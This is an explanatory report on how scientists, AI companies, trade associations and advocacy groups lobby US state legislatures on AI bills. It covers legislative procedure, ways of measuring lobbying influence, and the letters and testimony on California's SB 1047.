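# Scientists and industry lobbying on US state AI bills: who asked for what, and what changed

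## How a state AI bill becomes law and who tries to change it

State AI bills are proposed state laws on how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Langehennig and Roney (2026) observe in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* that state legislatures have become the main venue for AI policy in the United States. A company that wants to avoid a rule, or a researcher who wants one, now has to deal with state governments such as California's and New York's as well as the federal government. A bill can change at every step between the first draft and the governor's signature, and in New York it can also change after the governor signs it.

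### Two kinds of bill

Most of the disputes have been over two kinds of bill. The first kind, the frontier-model bill, regulates the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators usually define these models by the computing power or money used to train them, or by the developer's revenue. These bills are meant to prevent catastrophes. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for corporate lobbyists. MultiState said the bill would cover OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Frontier-model bills typically require a developer to write and publish a safety protocol (a plan for testing its models and limiting the worst risks) and to report serious incidents to the state.

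An automated-decision bill covers the use of AI in decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a flat. It applies to organisations that use the software as well as those that make it. One New York bill would have required landlords who screen applicants with automated tools to test every year whether the tools disadvantage particular groups, and to notify applicants at least 24 hours before using one. It failed, as did a similar New York bill on bank lending, according to the law firm Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). Bills like these would bind thousands of employers, banks and landlords, so they draw opponents who have no stake in a frontier-model bill.

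California, New York and Illinois now have frontier-model laws, which the American Enterprise Institute compares in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) describes a "near total collapse" in 2026 of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination. The bills below produced the best-documented disputes.

| Bill | Subject | Where it stands |
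|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Frontier models | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Frontier models | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Frontier models | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025; a separate act amending it followed in 2026 (Steptoe) |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Frontier models, with yearly outside audits | Became law in 2026 (Steptoe) |
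| Virginia HB 797 / SB 384 (2026) | Independent organisations that verify AI systems | Became law in 2026 (Steptoe) |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Automated decisions | Signed in 2024; the legislature postponed it in 2025 and cut it back heavily in 2026 (Brennen) |
| Connecticut SB 2 (2024) | Automated decisions | Died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto |
| Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | Automated decisions | Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025 |
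| California SB 7 (2025) | Automated decisions at work | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 |

### How many bills there are

These are a tiny share of all state AI bills. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 144 became law. Brennen, who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, counts 159 AI laws for the same year. For 2026, *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. By Brennen's count, states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date a year earlier.

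Many of these bills don't regulate anyone. Langehennig and Roney used a language model to sort 3,124 state AI bills, and people then checked the results. They classed 61.7% as regulatory and one in four as purely procedural, meaning that the bill set up a task force, a study or a report. Bills that mostly set up structures for government operations, which Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) call "responsible governance" bills, also pass more often than some other kinds. In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, they followed 386 bills from 2025 and found that 38.6% of the responsible governance bills had passed by October, compared with 15.5% of those on transparency and trust.

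Narrower definitions of an AI bill give much lower counts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked only bills that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI. It found 210 in 2025, 20 of which had passed the legislature or become law.

Groups lobbying on state AI bills choose counts that support their case. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) points to bills in nearly every state as evidence of fragmented rules and calls for one national approach. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), written for the Consumer Federation of America, answered the same argument a year earlier with a tracker that lists only bills applying generally to private organisations. The tracker held 56 bills, six of which had passed. Both sides' figures can be accurate, but the narrow counts are a much better guide for a company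 working out which new duties it faces.

### From draft to floor vote in California

A California bill often begins outside the legislature. According to Capitol Weekly, the group that proposes a bill and works for its passage is called the sponsor, and the senator or Assembly member who carries it is called the author. (In Congress, "sponsor" means the legislator.) The author sends the idea to the Legislative Counsel, the legislature's lawyers, who turn it into statutory language. According to the California State Assembly's public guide, the people who originated the idea may then check that the draft contains the provisions they want. An outside group probably has more say over the wording at this stage than at any later one. The public doesn't see this stage, because the public record starts with the printed bill.

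The bill then goes to one or more policy committees, which normally wait 30 days before hearing it. During that time, interest groups send position letters, which put them on record as supporting the bill, opposing it, or opposing it unless the author amends it. The author's office keeps a list of the letters. Before the hearing, committee staff publish an analysis that explains the bill, summarises the arguments and lists its supporters and opponents. Members can ask for amendments in return for their votes, and each round of amendments produces a newly printed, dated version of the bill. These records make the committee stage the best-documented part of the legislative process.

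A bill that would cost the state money goes next to the appropriations committee of whichever house has it, which can kill or rewrite the bill without giving a reason. Under the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *2025-26 Committee Rules*, the "suspense file", a holding list, receives any bill with a fiscal effect of $150,000 or more in a year and any bill whose main purpose is a task force or a study. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* set the threshold at $50,000 for the state's general fund. Twice a year each committee goes through its list and announces which bills will go forward, often with amendments. The Assembly committee takes no testimony at that point, and chairs typically do not explain their choices in public, as the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made* notes.

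CalMatters (2025) reported that the two committees stopped about a third of the 830 bills on suspense in the summer of 2024. Chris Micheli, a lobbyist, told CalMatters that lobbying at this stage means talking to committee staff and members, and above all to the chair. The committees are formally supposed to weigh only cost, but they also settle questions of policy. Lorena Gonzalez, a former Assembly appropriations chair, recalled that the chairs of policy committees would ask her to stop bills they had not dared to stop themselves. Gonzalez rejects the charge of secrecy because anyone can read the cost estimates and respond to them, but the estimates do not show who asked for a bill to be stopped.

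Recorded votes seldom show which legislators opposed a bill that failed. CalMatters found that of 2,403 bills that died in California's 2023–24 session, only 25 were voted down by a majority. Most of the rest died with no legislator on record against them.

A bill that survives needs 41 votes in the 80-member Assembly or 21 in the 40-member Senate, and then goes through the same process in the other house. If the second house changes the text, the first must agree to the changes, or a conference committee of three members from each house negotiates a single version. Late amendments can move quickly at this stage, and, according to the Assembly's guide, people following a bill can easily miss the conference meetings.

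### The governor's desk, and New York's long wait

California's governor normally has 12 days to sign a bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned. A governor who vetoes a bill gives the reasons in a public veto message. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but almost never does. The governor's staff have usually followed a bill for months by the time it reaches the governor, so a private warning from them can change the text well before then.

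New York works differently, which has shaped the state's main AI law. The state constitution gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill, but sets no deadline for the legislature to deliver one. By long custom, lawmakers wait until the governor asks. *The Bill Passed*, a guide by the government-reform group Reinvent Albany, explains that the governor's office calls up simple bills first and contentious ones last, sometimes on New Year's Eve, and in the meantime consults supporters, opponents and occasionally independent experts. NYPIRG's *Governor Hochul Has a Busy Week* adds that the office often delays asking for a bill when staff have concerns about it, or when they expect a veto and the bill is popular with voters. Late delivery gives opponents up to six more months to lobby the governor's office after the legislature's public votes are over.

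They usually lobby for a chapter amendment, in which the governor agrees to sign a bill if legislative leaders and the bill's lead legislators promise to pass a second law containing the governor's changes. Bragg and Mellins (2024), in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, found that Hochul had amended about one bill in seven this way, twice the rate of her predecessor. Very few people take part in the talks, and the public record consists of the governor's memo and, months later, the text of the second law. Bragg and Mellins describe a bill to unmask the owners of limited liability companies. A real estate lobby objected to the bill's public database of owners, and Hochul's office got the database removed in the closed talks. Hochul defends the practice as a product of respectful cooperation with the legislature. Brad Hoylman-Sigal, the state senator who sponsored that bill,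 thought an amended law was better than a veto. Reinvent Albany, one of the bill's main supporters, would have preferred a veto so that the public could see what had happened.

No law requires the legislature to pass the promised changes, though MultiState knew of no case in which it had refused. Use of these powers has grown. In 2025 Hochul vetoed or negotiated amendments to 228 of the 856 bills the legislature passed, according to New York Focus' *Here’s Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025). The RAISE Act was one of the 228. The legislature passed it in June, and Hochul signed it in December with amendments that, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025), essentially matched it to California's law.

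### Who does the lobbying

Academic researchers bring expertise and reputation to these debates but usually have few lobbying staff. They write open letters, testify and sit on expert panels. Researchers at AI companies have comparable expertise and often know more about the newest models, but their employers have interests in the outcome.

The companies lobby directly and through trade associations, which businesses pay to represent their common interests. One is CCIA, whose members come from across communications and technology. A company can oppose a bill through an association without signing anything itself, though some members may not share the association's position. Venture firms, which buy stakes in young companies in the hope of selling them later at a profit, worry that rules written for large companies will also apply to the startups they invest in. Andreessen Horowitz, a large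 investor in AI companies, was among the most active opponents of SB 1047. Investors and companies also give to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums to help or hurt candidates if they do not coordinate with the candidates' campaigns.

AI safety groups are non-profits that work on catastrophic risks from AI, and in the states they work mainly on frontier-model bills. The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, has received large grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of this field. Civil rights, consumer and labour groups focus more on automated decisions, which may lose their members a job or a loan. These groups have standing in state capitals that the newer safety groups lack. Gonzalez, the former appropriations chair, now leads the California Labor Federation. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of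 Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) describes Hochul as steering between policies that unions back and those that industry and trade associations want.

Scientists and AI companies were each divided over SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, opposed it. LeCun was then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Li had co-founded a startup with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Among the supporters, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that sells AI safety tools, and gave up his stake during the debate. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, while several of those companies opposed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta were against the bill, Anthropic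 asked for changes and then cautiously favoured the result, and Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which trade associations opposed.

Denford and colleagues compared states to see which combinations of conditions go with AI bills passing or stalling. They found that bills tend not to pass in rich, Democratic-leaning states, and speculate that powerful technology companies there persuade legislators to slow the bills down. But they also found fewer failed bills in states with strong business environments, and suggest that companies there help with the drafting. Both explanations are guesses, because the six conditions in the analysis cover income, poverty, skills, business climate and party, and none measures lobbying.

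## How to tell whether an argument changed a bill

The effect of lobbying is hard to measure because a bill can change in the way a group requested without the request having caused the change. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) treats influence as a causal link between what a group wants from a decision and the decision itself. To establish that link, a researcher has to compare the bill that passed with the bill that would have passed if the group had stayed silent, but nobody can observe the second bill.

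To judge whether a group influenced a bill, political scientists mostly compare its requests with the result (preference attainment), reconstruct the dated sequence of requests, drafts and decisions (process tracing), or ask participants who they think mattered. Dür reviewed these methods for studying the European Union, but the difficulties are much the same in US state legislatures.

### Comparing requests with results

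Measuring preference attainment requires a record of what a group wanted and a final text to compare it with. Dür, for example, split the EU's position in the Doha trade talks into 19 aspects and checked how many matched the demands of business groups. For a state bill, the list of demands usually comes from the group's position letter.

Take an invented case. A research association writes to the author of a frontier-model bill and asks for six changes.

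| Request | Granted? | Another explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt university research | Yes | The state's universities asked for it too |
| Allow a week, not a day, to report incidents | Yes | Two trade associations asked for it too |
| Drop a licensing requirement | Yes | The author had promised this before the letter arrived |
| Publish test results in a common format | Yes | None on record |
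| Require an outside audit every year | No | |
| Fund computing power for universities | No | |

The attainment ratio is the number of changes granted divided by the number requested, which here is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. But other groups also wanted two of the four changes, and the bill's author had already promised another. That leaves one request in six, or 17%, that can be credited to this association alone. This lower figure may understate the association's influence, because its letter could have added weight to a request that others were making. It could also overstate that influence if legislative staff had thought of the common format themselves. Anthropic's requests for changes to SB 1047 can be scored the same way.

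The ratio also counts every request equally. As Dür points out, a group that wins on only 20% of issues may have won on all the issues it cares about. Small requests are probably easier to win, too. *When Will They Listen?*, a study published by the Mercatus Center, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues raised in public comments on economically important federal rules. They did so more than half the time when a commenter wanted clearer language, and significantly less often when the commenter wanted a different policy. A letter full of drafting corrections could therefore score better than one that persuaded legislators to remove a bill's central duty.

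Position letters are also bargaining documents. A company may ask for more than it wants so that it can give something up later, which lowers its score. Another may ask only for what staff have hinted they will accept, which raises its score. A group that spends a month fighting a hostile amendment can score zero even if it defeats the amendment, because the bill's text doesn't change.

The starting point for comparison also matters. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of success differ depending on whether researchers consider what would happen if the proposal failed. Suppose a company wants no law at all, and the legislature passes a bill with every amendment the company requested. The company has done very well compared with the first draft, but it has lost compared with having no law.

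One alternative is to compare groups in pairs and give a point to the one whose initial position was closer to the final decision. Dür notes that this makes the scoring transparent, but the number of comparisons grows quickly, with ten groups making 45 pairs. The method also penalises groups with extreme positions. A group that asked for a ban and got strict licensing may have changed the outcome more than any other group, yet still score lower than a moderate group that had no effect.

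Despite these problems, preference attainment can detect influence that left no record, such as a private call to a committee chair, because the effect should still be visible in the bill's text. But it also counts coincidences as influence, so Dür expects the method to overestimate influence.

### Reconstructing the sequence

Researchers use process tracing to try to fill in the steps between a request and a result. They ask what the group wanted, whom it reached, how those people responded and what they then changed. Dates can rule out some explanations. If the draft of 20 May already contains a change, a letter of 1 June didn't cause it, though an earlier phone call from the same group might have. A new clause that repeats an odd phrase from one letter is much better evidence of that letter's influence than a clause that merely goes in the direction the group wanted.

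California prints each amended version of a bill with deletions struck through and additions in italics, so anyone can see what changed between two dates. Researchers have made similar comparisons for federal regulations, which agencies publish in draft for public comment before adopting them. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules, and used language models to match comments to particular provisions. Agencies took wording directly from 10.8% of the comments on provisions they later modified, and from 26% of the comments on provisions they added.

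Shared wording suggests where a change came from, but many changes can't be traced to anyone. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, compared draft and final texts in 36 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency revised 69.0% of the legal obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the rest. This gap may not reflect influence, because the difference between obligations within the same rulemaking was smaller and could have been chance. Perhaps some rulemakings attract both more comments and more revisions. Most of the revisions were to obligations that nobody had commented on.

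Fan and Yao also found that text-similarity software could not reliably tell editorial polishing from a change in substance, so a person still has to read the amendments. A one-word change from "shall" to "may" can turn a duty into an option, while a complete redraft of a definition may change nothing that matters.

When a decision was made in private, a strict researcher using process tracing may conclude that lobbying had no effect only because no evidence survives. Dür therefore expects the method to underestimate influence. The most obvious gap in the evidence in California is the suspense file, and in New York it is the private talks over chapter amendments. The amount of visible lobbying can't make up for this missing evidence. Dür gives the example of European farm policy, where officials are likely to anticipate the reaction of farm lobbies before they propose a reform, which may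 leave the lobbies with little to do.

A researcher who starts with the first printed bill will also miss anything that shaped which options were considered beforehand, including who sat on an expert panel such as the one that preceded SB 53. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, where the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach argues that their accounts of technological progress made some forms of regulation seem infeasible or even un-American. The study does not trace these arguments into any bill, so it is stronger evidence of access and framing than of changes to legislation.

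### Asking the people involved

Surveys and interviews are the simplest method, and they can cover private meetings, public campaigns and elections. But they measure what people believe about influence. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence to impress clients, and legislators have reason to understate it to look independent. Some lobbyists also play down their success to avoid provoking opponents into organising. In research on European trade policy that Dür describes, non-governmental organisations complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of non-governmental organisations. Outside experts may be no more reliable if they just repeat a group's reputation.

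*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines a survey with process tracing of AI bills that became law in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. The researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices (about 2%) answered. They conclude that academics' credibility with both parties helped early AI bills, and that lobbying later became more coordinated. This is some of the most direct evidence about scientists in state AI policy, but the case studies include only bills that passed. If academics backed just as many bills that failed, their support may have made little difference. The survey also ended in early 2022, before the large fights over frontier models.

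Dür recommends combining methods, since preference attainment tends to overestimate influence and process tracing tends to underestimate it. This works well when the results agree, but when they disagree, no formula reconciles them, and the researcher has to decide which record is more likely to be incomplete.

### Other reasons a bill might change

Even when a request comes before a change and closely matches it, something else may explain the change, often the governor's own goals. A governor may want to run for president, keep a large employer in the state or protect income tax revenue from a booming industry, and may weaken a bill for those reasons before any company asks. Political scientists call the last two structural power, meaning that officials respond to where businesses might invest, whatever their lobbyists argue. A change made for those reasons benefits industry, but it doesn't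 show that an industry argument convinced anyone. The best way to check for these motives is to look at the governor's earlier statements and decisions on similar bills.

A bill can fail because of its cost even when it faces no organised opposition. *Does Money Buy Power* (2007) describes a proposal to repeal a federal excise tax that was popular, had good press coverage and faced no organised opposition. In May 2000 it passed the House with only two votes against. The Senate ran out of time, and by the next session the federal budget surplus was gone and repeal no longer had a chance. In a state legislature, a bill's author might remove an expensive new agency to get the bill through the appropriations committee. Companies that disliked the agency would then appear to have won an argument about regulation.

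A bill can also change to match a group's request because most voters already wanted the change, or because of a news event. If a chatbot scandal breaks in July and legislators add a child-safety clause in August, a letter from June that requested the clause may have had little to do with it. The scandal is the more likely cause if other bills on the same subject changed in the same weeks, or if the bill's author had rejected the request before the scandal. Legislators may still have taken the clause's wording from the letter, but they probably voted for it because of the scandal.

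Legislators also copy other states, or wait for them. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) tested this alongside economic and political explanations, using 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. States were less likely to adopt an AI law when unemployment or inflation was high, and somewhat more likely under unified Democratic control. A law in a neighbouring or politically similar state made no detectable difference. But the study measured whether a state adopted a law, not whether it borrowed the text, and the RAISE Act's final amendments look like borrowed text. The inflation result also deserves caution, because the study used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year.

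Parinandi and colleagues also analysed more than 1,700 individual votes in 32 roll calls. On AI bills that protected consumers, being a Republican lowered the estimated probability of a yes vote from 99.8% to 84%. Even the lower figure is high because bills that reach a final vote usually pass, so final votes are a poor place to look for the effects of arguments. The study has no measure of lobbying, so it can't show whether lobbying mattered more or less than unemployment or party.

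A group may ask only for what it expects to get. A lobbyist who hears privately that legislators will move a deadline can request the new deadline, then tell clients that the request succeeded. The public documents would show the request coming before the change, just as they would if the request had caused it. Showing that the decision came first would require a private draft, an email or a candid account from someone involved.

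### Persuasion, cover and help for allies

An official may cite an argument because it changed their decision, or as cover for a decision they had already made. For example, a governor who wants to veto a bill to please investors can quote a scientist's doubts about its technical definitions. Even if those doubts are sound, quoting them in the veto message doesn't show that they caused the veto.

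An argument is more likely to have served as cover for a decision if the official held the same position before hearing it, ignored it on another bill where it applied equally well, or stuck to the decision after the bill's author fixed the problem. Persuasion is more plausible if the official changed course soon after receiving new information, and changed only the part of the bill that the information concerned. None of these tests is conclusive. Cover can also affect the outcome, because some decisions would be too embarrassing without a respectable reason. For example, a professor's letter may make a veto possible even if it doesn't change the governor's mind.

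Much lobbying doesn't try to change minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) addresses the long-standing puzzle of why lobbyists in Washington spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. If lobbying were mainly persuasion, lobbyists should concentrate on the undecided. If it were mainly an exchange of campaign money for votes, donors should concentrate on the undecided too, but they give most to their allies. The sums are also puzzlingly small. One study the paper cites implied that farm groups had bought votes on a 1985 farm bill for about $180 extra each. And groups with no campaign money to offer still get plenty of meetings.

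Hall and Deardorff argue that legislators care about many issues but lack the time and staff to work on all of them. Lobbyists give allied legislators free research, draft amendments and news about how colleagues will vote. This help lets the legislators do more to act on their opinions, but doesn't change those opinions. Hall and Deardorff accept that persuasion also happens, but think the conditions for it are relatively uncommon.

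If lobbying works mainly by helping legislators who already agree, the effect of an AI safety group or a trade association should show up in how much its allies get done, and often not in votes. The signs would be in what the bill's author does: whether they answer technical objections in committee, have replacement language ready when a member asks for an amendment, or keep pushing a bill that would otherwise have lapsed. This closely fits the role of a bill sponsor in California. The theory concerns Congress, but legislators may need outside help more in states where they have fewer staff. The theory also implies that a scientist who advises a sympathetic author can matter a good deal without winning over an opponent.

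### What federal comments show about evidence

Research on evidence in AI policy draws mostly on comments to federal agencies, because the agencies keep public files of them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments from 40 federal proceedings on AI, then compared comments of equal length. Those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from individual businesses. Comments from private individuals contained the fewest. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

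These results count against the idea that companies dominate the comment process by submitting large amounts of technical evidence, but they don't show that industry as a whole supplies little evidence. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses did, so firms may leave that work to their associations. Tran and colleagues also left out reports attached to comments as supplements, and counting citations doesn't establish whether the sources were relevant or good. Most importantly, they did not measure whether the evidence had any effect.

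Other work suggests that an agency citing a comment is a weak sign that the comment succeeded. Tran and colleagues report a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes organised groups submitting huge comments, apparently to prepare for later lawsuits.

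*Why Comment?* (Kinnard 2026) examined comments from members of Congress on rules proposed by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The agency responded more to high-quality comments than to those from powerful members such as committee chairs. However, Kinnard measured responsiveness by citations in the final rules. Given Love's result, some of those well-argued comments probably received a careful reply without changing the rule.

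Levin (2025), in the *Yale Law Journal Forum*, traces how the courts came to treat responding to comments as a procedural duty that federal law imposes on agencies. State legislators have no comparable duty to answer a position letter. They can amend a bill because of a scientific argument, a favour to a colleague or an approaching election, and they don't have to say which. A federal success rate such as 42% therefore can't be used as an estimate for the California or New York legislature. The federal research does show that agencies often acknowledge an argument without acting on it, even though they must give reasons. A summary of the same argument in a state committee analysis is therefore no evidence that it changed a vote.

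### Money and what lobbying filings leave out

The most thorough study of money and lobbying covers federal lobbying in Washington, D.C. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, followed 98 issues. These were selected at random, according to Leech and Pfaff, which avoids the usual problem of studying only famous fights. The team interviewed more than 300 people, studied 20,000 lobbying reports and tracked each issue for four years, according to Endeavors, a research magazine at the University of North Carolina. They found no correlation between money spent and which side won. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

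Money can still matter. The study compared groups that were already lobbying, and a group with no money may never get its issue onto the agenda. Existing law may also reflect victories that wealthy groups won years earlier. The study found a tremendous bias in favour of the status quo, which for most AI companies has meant few binding rules. A company that opposes a new AI bill therefore starts with an advantage that doesn't appear in its spending. The research also predates super PACs, so it offers little evidence about the threat of unlimited spending against a legislator.

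State lobbying filings can help show whether an argument changed a bill, but the information in them is limited. In California, organisations that employ lobbyists report each quarter which bills they lobbied on and how much they paid for lobbying. They can give a single total for all the bills, and they don't have to report whether they supported or opposed each one, whom their lobbyists met or what changes they requested. Some states require more detail. New York requires lobbyists to identify the officials or bodies they contacted, and Colorado requires them to record whether a client supports, opposes, wants to amend or is only monitoring a bill.

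Even these fuller filings leave out the arguments lobbyists made. A trade association's report doesn't show which member pressed for the association's position. A professor who writes an unpaid letter usually doesn't have to file anything, so spending records cover industry much better than they cover scientists. Quarterly reports also don't show the order of events. A company that lists a bill in its July-to-September report may have lobbied before the last amendments, after them, or only once the bill had reached the governor.

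## Sponsors, letters and testimony on California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write a safety protocol, test each model for the ability to cause a catastrophe, and keep the means to shut it down. Three outside groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund; Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns for limits on AI; and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy, including the market power of large technology companies.

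### What the sponsors gained by starting early

Wiener published an outline of the bill in September 2023 to invite comments, but got few. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), Wiener told the committee on 18 June 2024 that heavy feedback had begun only about two months earlier. The bill had its first committee hearing before that feedback began. Local News Matters reported that Wiener's office started listening to people in the technology industry in the autumn of 2023. But for about half a year, most of the organised interest probably came from the bill's supporters.

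The public record doesn't show which sponsor suggested which clause, but it does show that sympathetic experts didn't get everything they wanted. Wiener told the committee that technologists and others had pressed for a government licence for powerful models, a right for private citizens to sue, and strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Wiener refused all three. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training). This central threshold did not originate with the sponsors, since President Biden's executive order on AI had already used it.

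The Center for AI Safety also benefited from a one-sentence statement it had published in May 2023, before the bill existed, calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Legislative staff in both houses quoted it. When Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, wrote that the dangers had "no basis in reality", staff answered in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* with the statement and with Hinton's endorsement of the bill. The statement carried more weight than an ordinary letter from a sponsor would have, because staff could treat it as the opinion of the whole field, including executives whose companies later opposed the bill.

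Assembly staff sided with the sponsors even more openly. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), they opened with a warning from current and former AI company employees and told members that the bill's requirements "are not onerous".

### Counting the letters

The early committee analyses listed more supporters than opponents, but the last register, as these lists are called, went heavily against the bill.

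| Register | Support | Oppose | Conditional positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary, 2 April 2024 | 41 | 9 | None listed |
| Assembly Privacy, 18 June 2024 | 39 | 19 | 2 support if amended, 2 oppose unless amended |
| Senate tally, late August 2024 | Fewer than a third as many as opposed | More than 150 | Not reported |

The late figures come from Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*, which counted AI companies, venture firms, trade groups, members of Congress and San Francisco Mayor London Breed among the opponents. The ratio implies about 50 supporters, so support had barely grown since April, while opposition had grown about eightfold since June.

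A few organisers produced most of these names. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) wrote for a coalition of trade associations. Ten opponents joined between April and June, and only two of them, the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, mainly represent technology companies. The others included the California Land Title Association, two firms that handle insurance claims and medical care for injured workers, and the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members supply barriers for roadworks. CalChamber probably recruited them from its usual allies. A land title association may sincerely dislike the bill, but its letter counts the same as one from TechNet, which represented several of the largest AI companies.

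The supporters' list has the same weakness. Many of the 39 supporters signed a joint letter from "labs, startups, and other entities", and at least seven were research, training or student groups in the small field of AI safety, some of which share funders. Neither June list included a company that was then training a frontier model.

The registers also omit some participants and oversimplify positions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, was on the April list but not the June one, probably because it had not sent the new committee a letter. Its representative still spoke for the bill at the June hearing. In April the Institute was listed simply as a supporter, even though it wanted a tougher bill with mandatory outside audits and a lower threshold for catastrophe. Chamber of Progress praised CalCompute, the public computing cluster that the bill would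 have created, but was listed simply as an opponent.

In the summer, investors began organising too. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Y Combinator, which funds and trains new startups, organised a letter that more than 130 founders signed. That is nearly as many names as the Senate's entire tally of opponents, so the tally could vary greatly depending on whether staff count a joint letter once or once per signature. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute told Pluribus News that venture firms had made the opposition look broader than it was by activating a network of AI companies. Klein had an interest in saying so, but the form letter and the founders' letter fit his account.

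The letters had at most a modest effect on the legislature's votes. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May and approved the Assembly's version 30 to 9 in August, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). By then many opponents were writing to persuade Governor Newsom, and a long list of opponents may matter more to a governor looking for reasons to veto a bill.

### What witnesses told the Assembly

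At the June hearing, each side had two main witnesses, who could speak for two minutes each. Everyone else could give only their name, organisation and position. Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old founder of Encode Justice, and Ari Kagan, a startup founder speaking for Economic Security California Action, argued for the bill. Both pointed out that the large AI companies had already voluntarily promised similar safety tests. Kagan added that companies that keep voluntary promises fall behind those that don't.

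Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a non-profit that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, gave the most useful testimony and took no position on the bill. When Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked what the safety tests would involve, Painter estimated that they took less than ten weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and several million. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is under 10% of the training cost. Painter cautioned that methods were still emerging and costs would vary. His estimate also leaves out lawyers, audits and the cost of delaying a product, so it covers only part of the compliance costs the industry complained about.

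Opponents called the head of a small San Diego weather-forecasting company to testify. The witness described AI as linear algebra and argued that the state should punish harmful uses of it. The witness conceded that the company's model "would not be covered by this bill in all honesty", but said the company might spend $100 million on training over its lifetime. That total wouldn't have brought it under the bill, because the threshold applied to the cost of training a single model. The witness's more serious concern, which the threshold doesn't address, was that small companies would suffer if the state shut down a large model they had built on.

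Ronak Daylami of CalChamber said the committee's amendments were the most substantial so far but did little to address CalChamber's main concerns, above all developers' liability for what other people do with their models. Daylami's coalition and Joe Patterson, the committee's vice chair, were still reading the amendments. Patterson complained that he had had too little time to hear from those affected, and the committee chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, apologised for the short notice. The two-minute speeches are unlikely to have changed many minds, because some of the members and witnesses had not finished reading the text.

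### The scientists' arguments

Hinton based his case for the bill on experts' failure to predict AI's progress. In a statement that Senate staff quoted, he wrote that forty years earlier nobody, himself included, would have predicted how far the technology would progress. He still expected AI to save lives through science and medicine, but wanted a law "with real teeth" for the risks. Bengio argued that systems above a certain level of capability could endanger democracy and public safety, so developers should test them first. He called the bill a major step towards the requirements he had recommended to legislators, which suggests he preferred something stricter.

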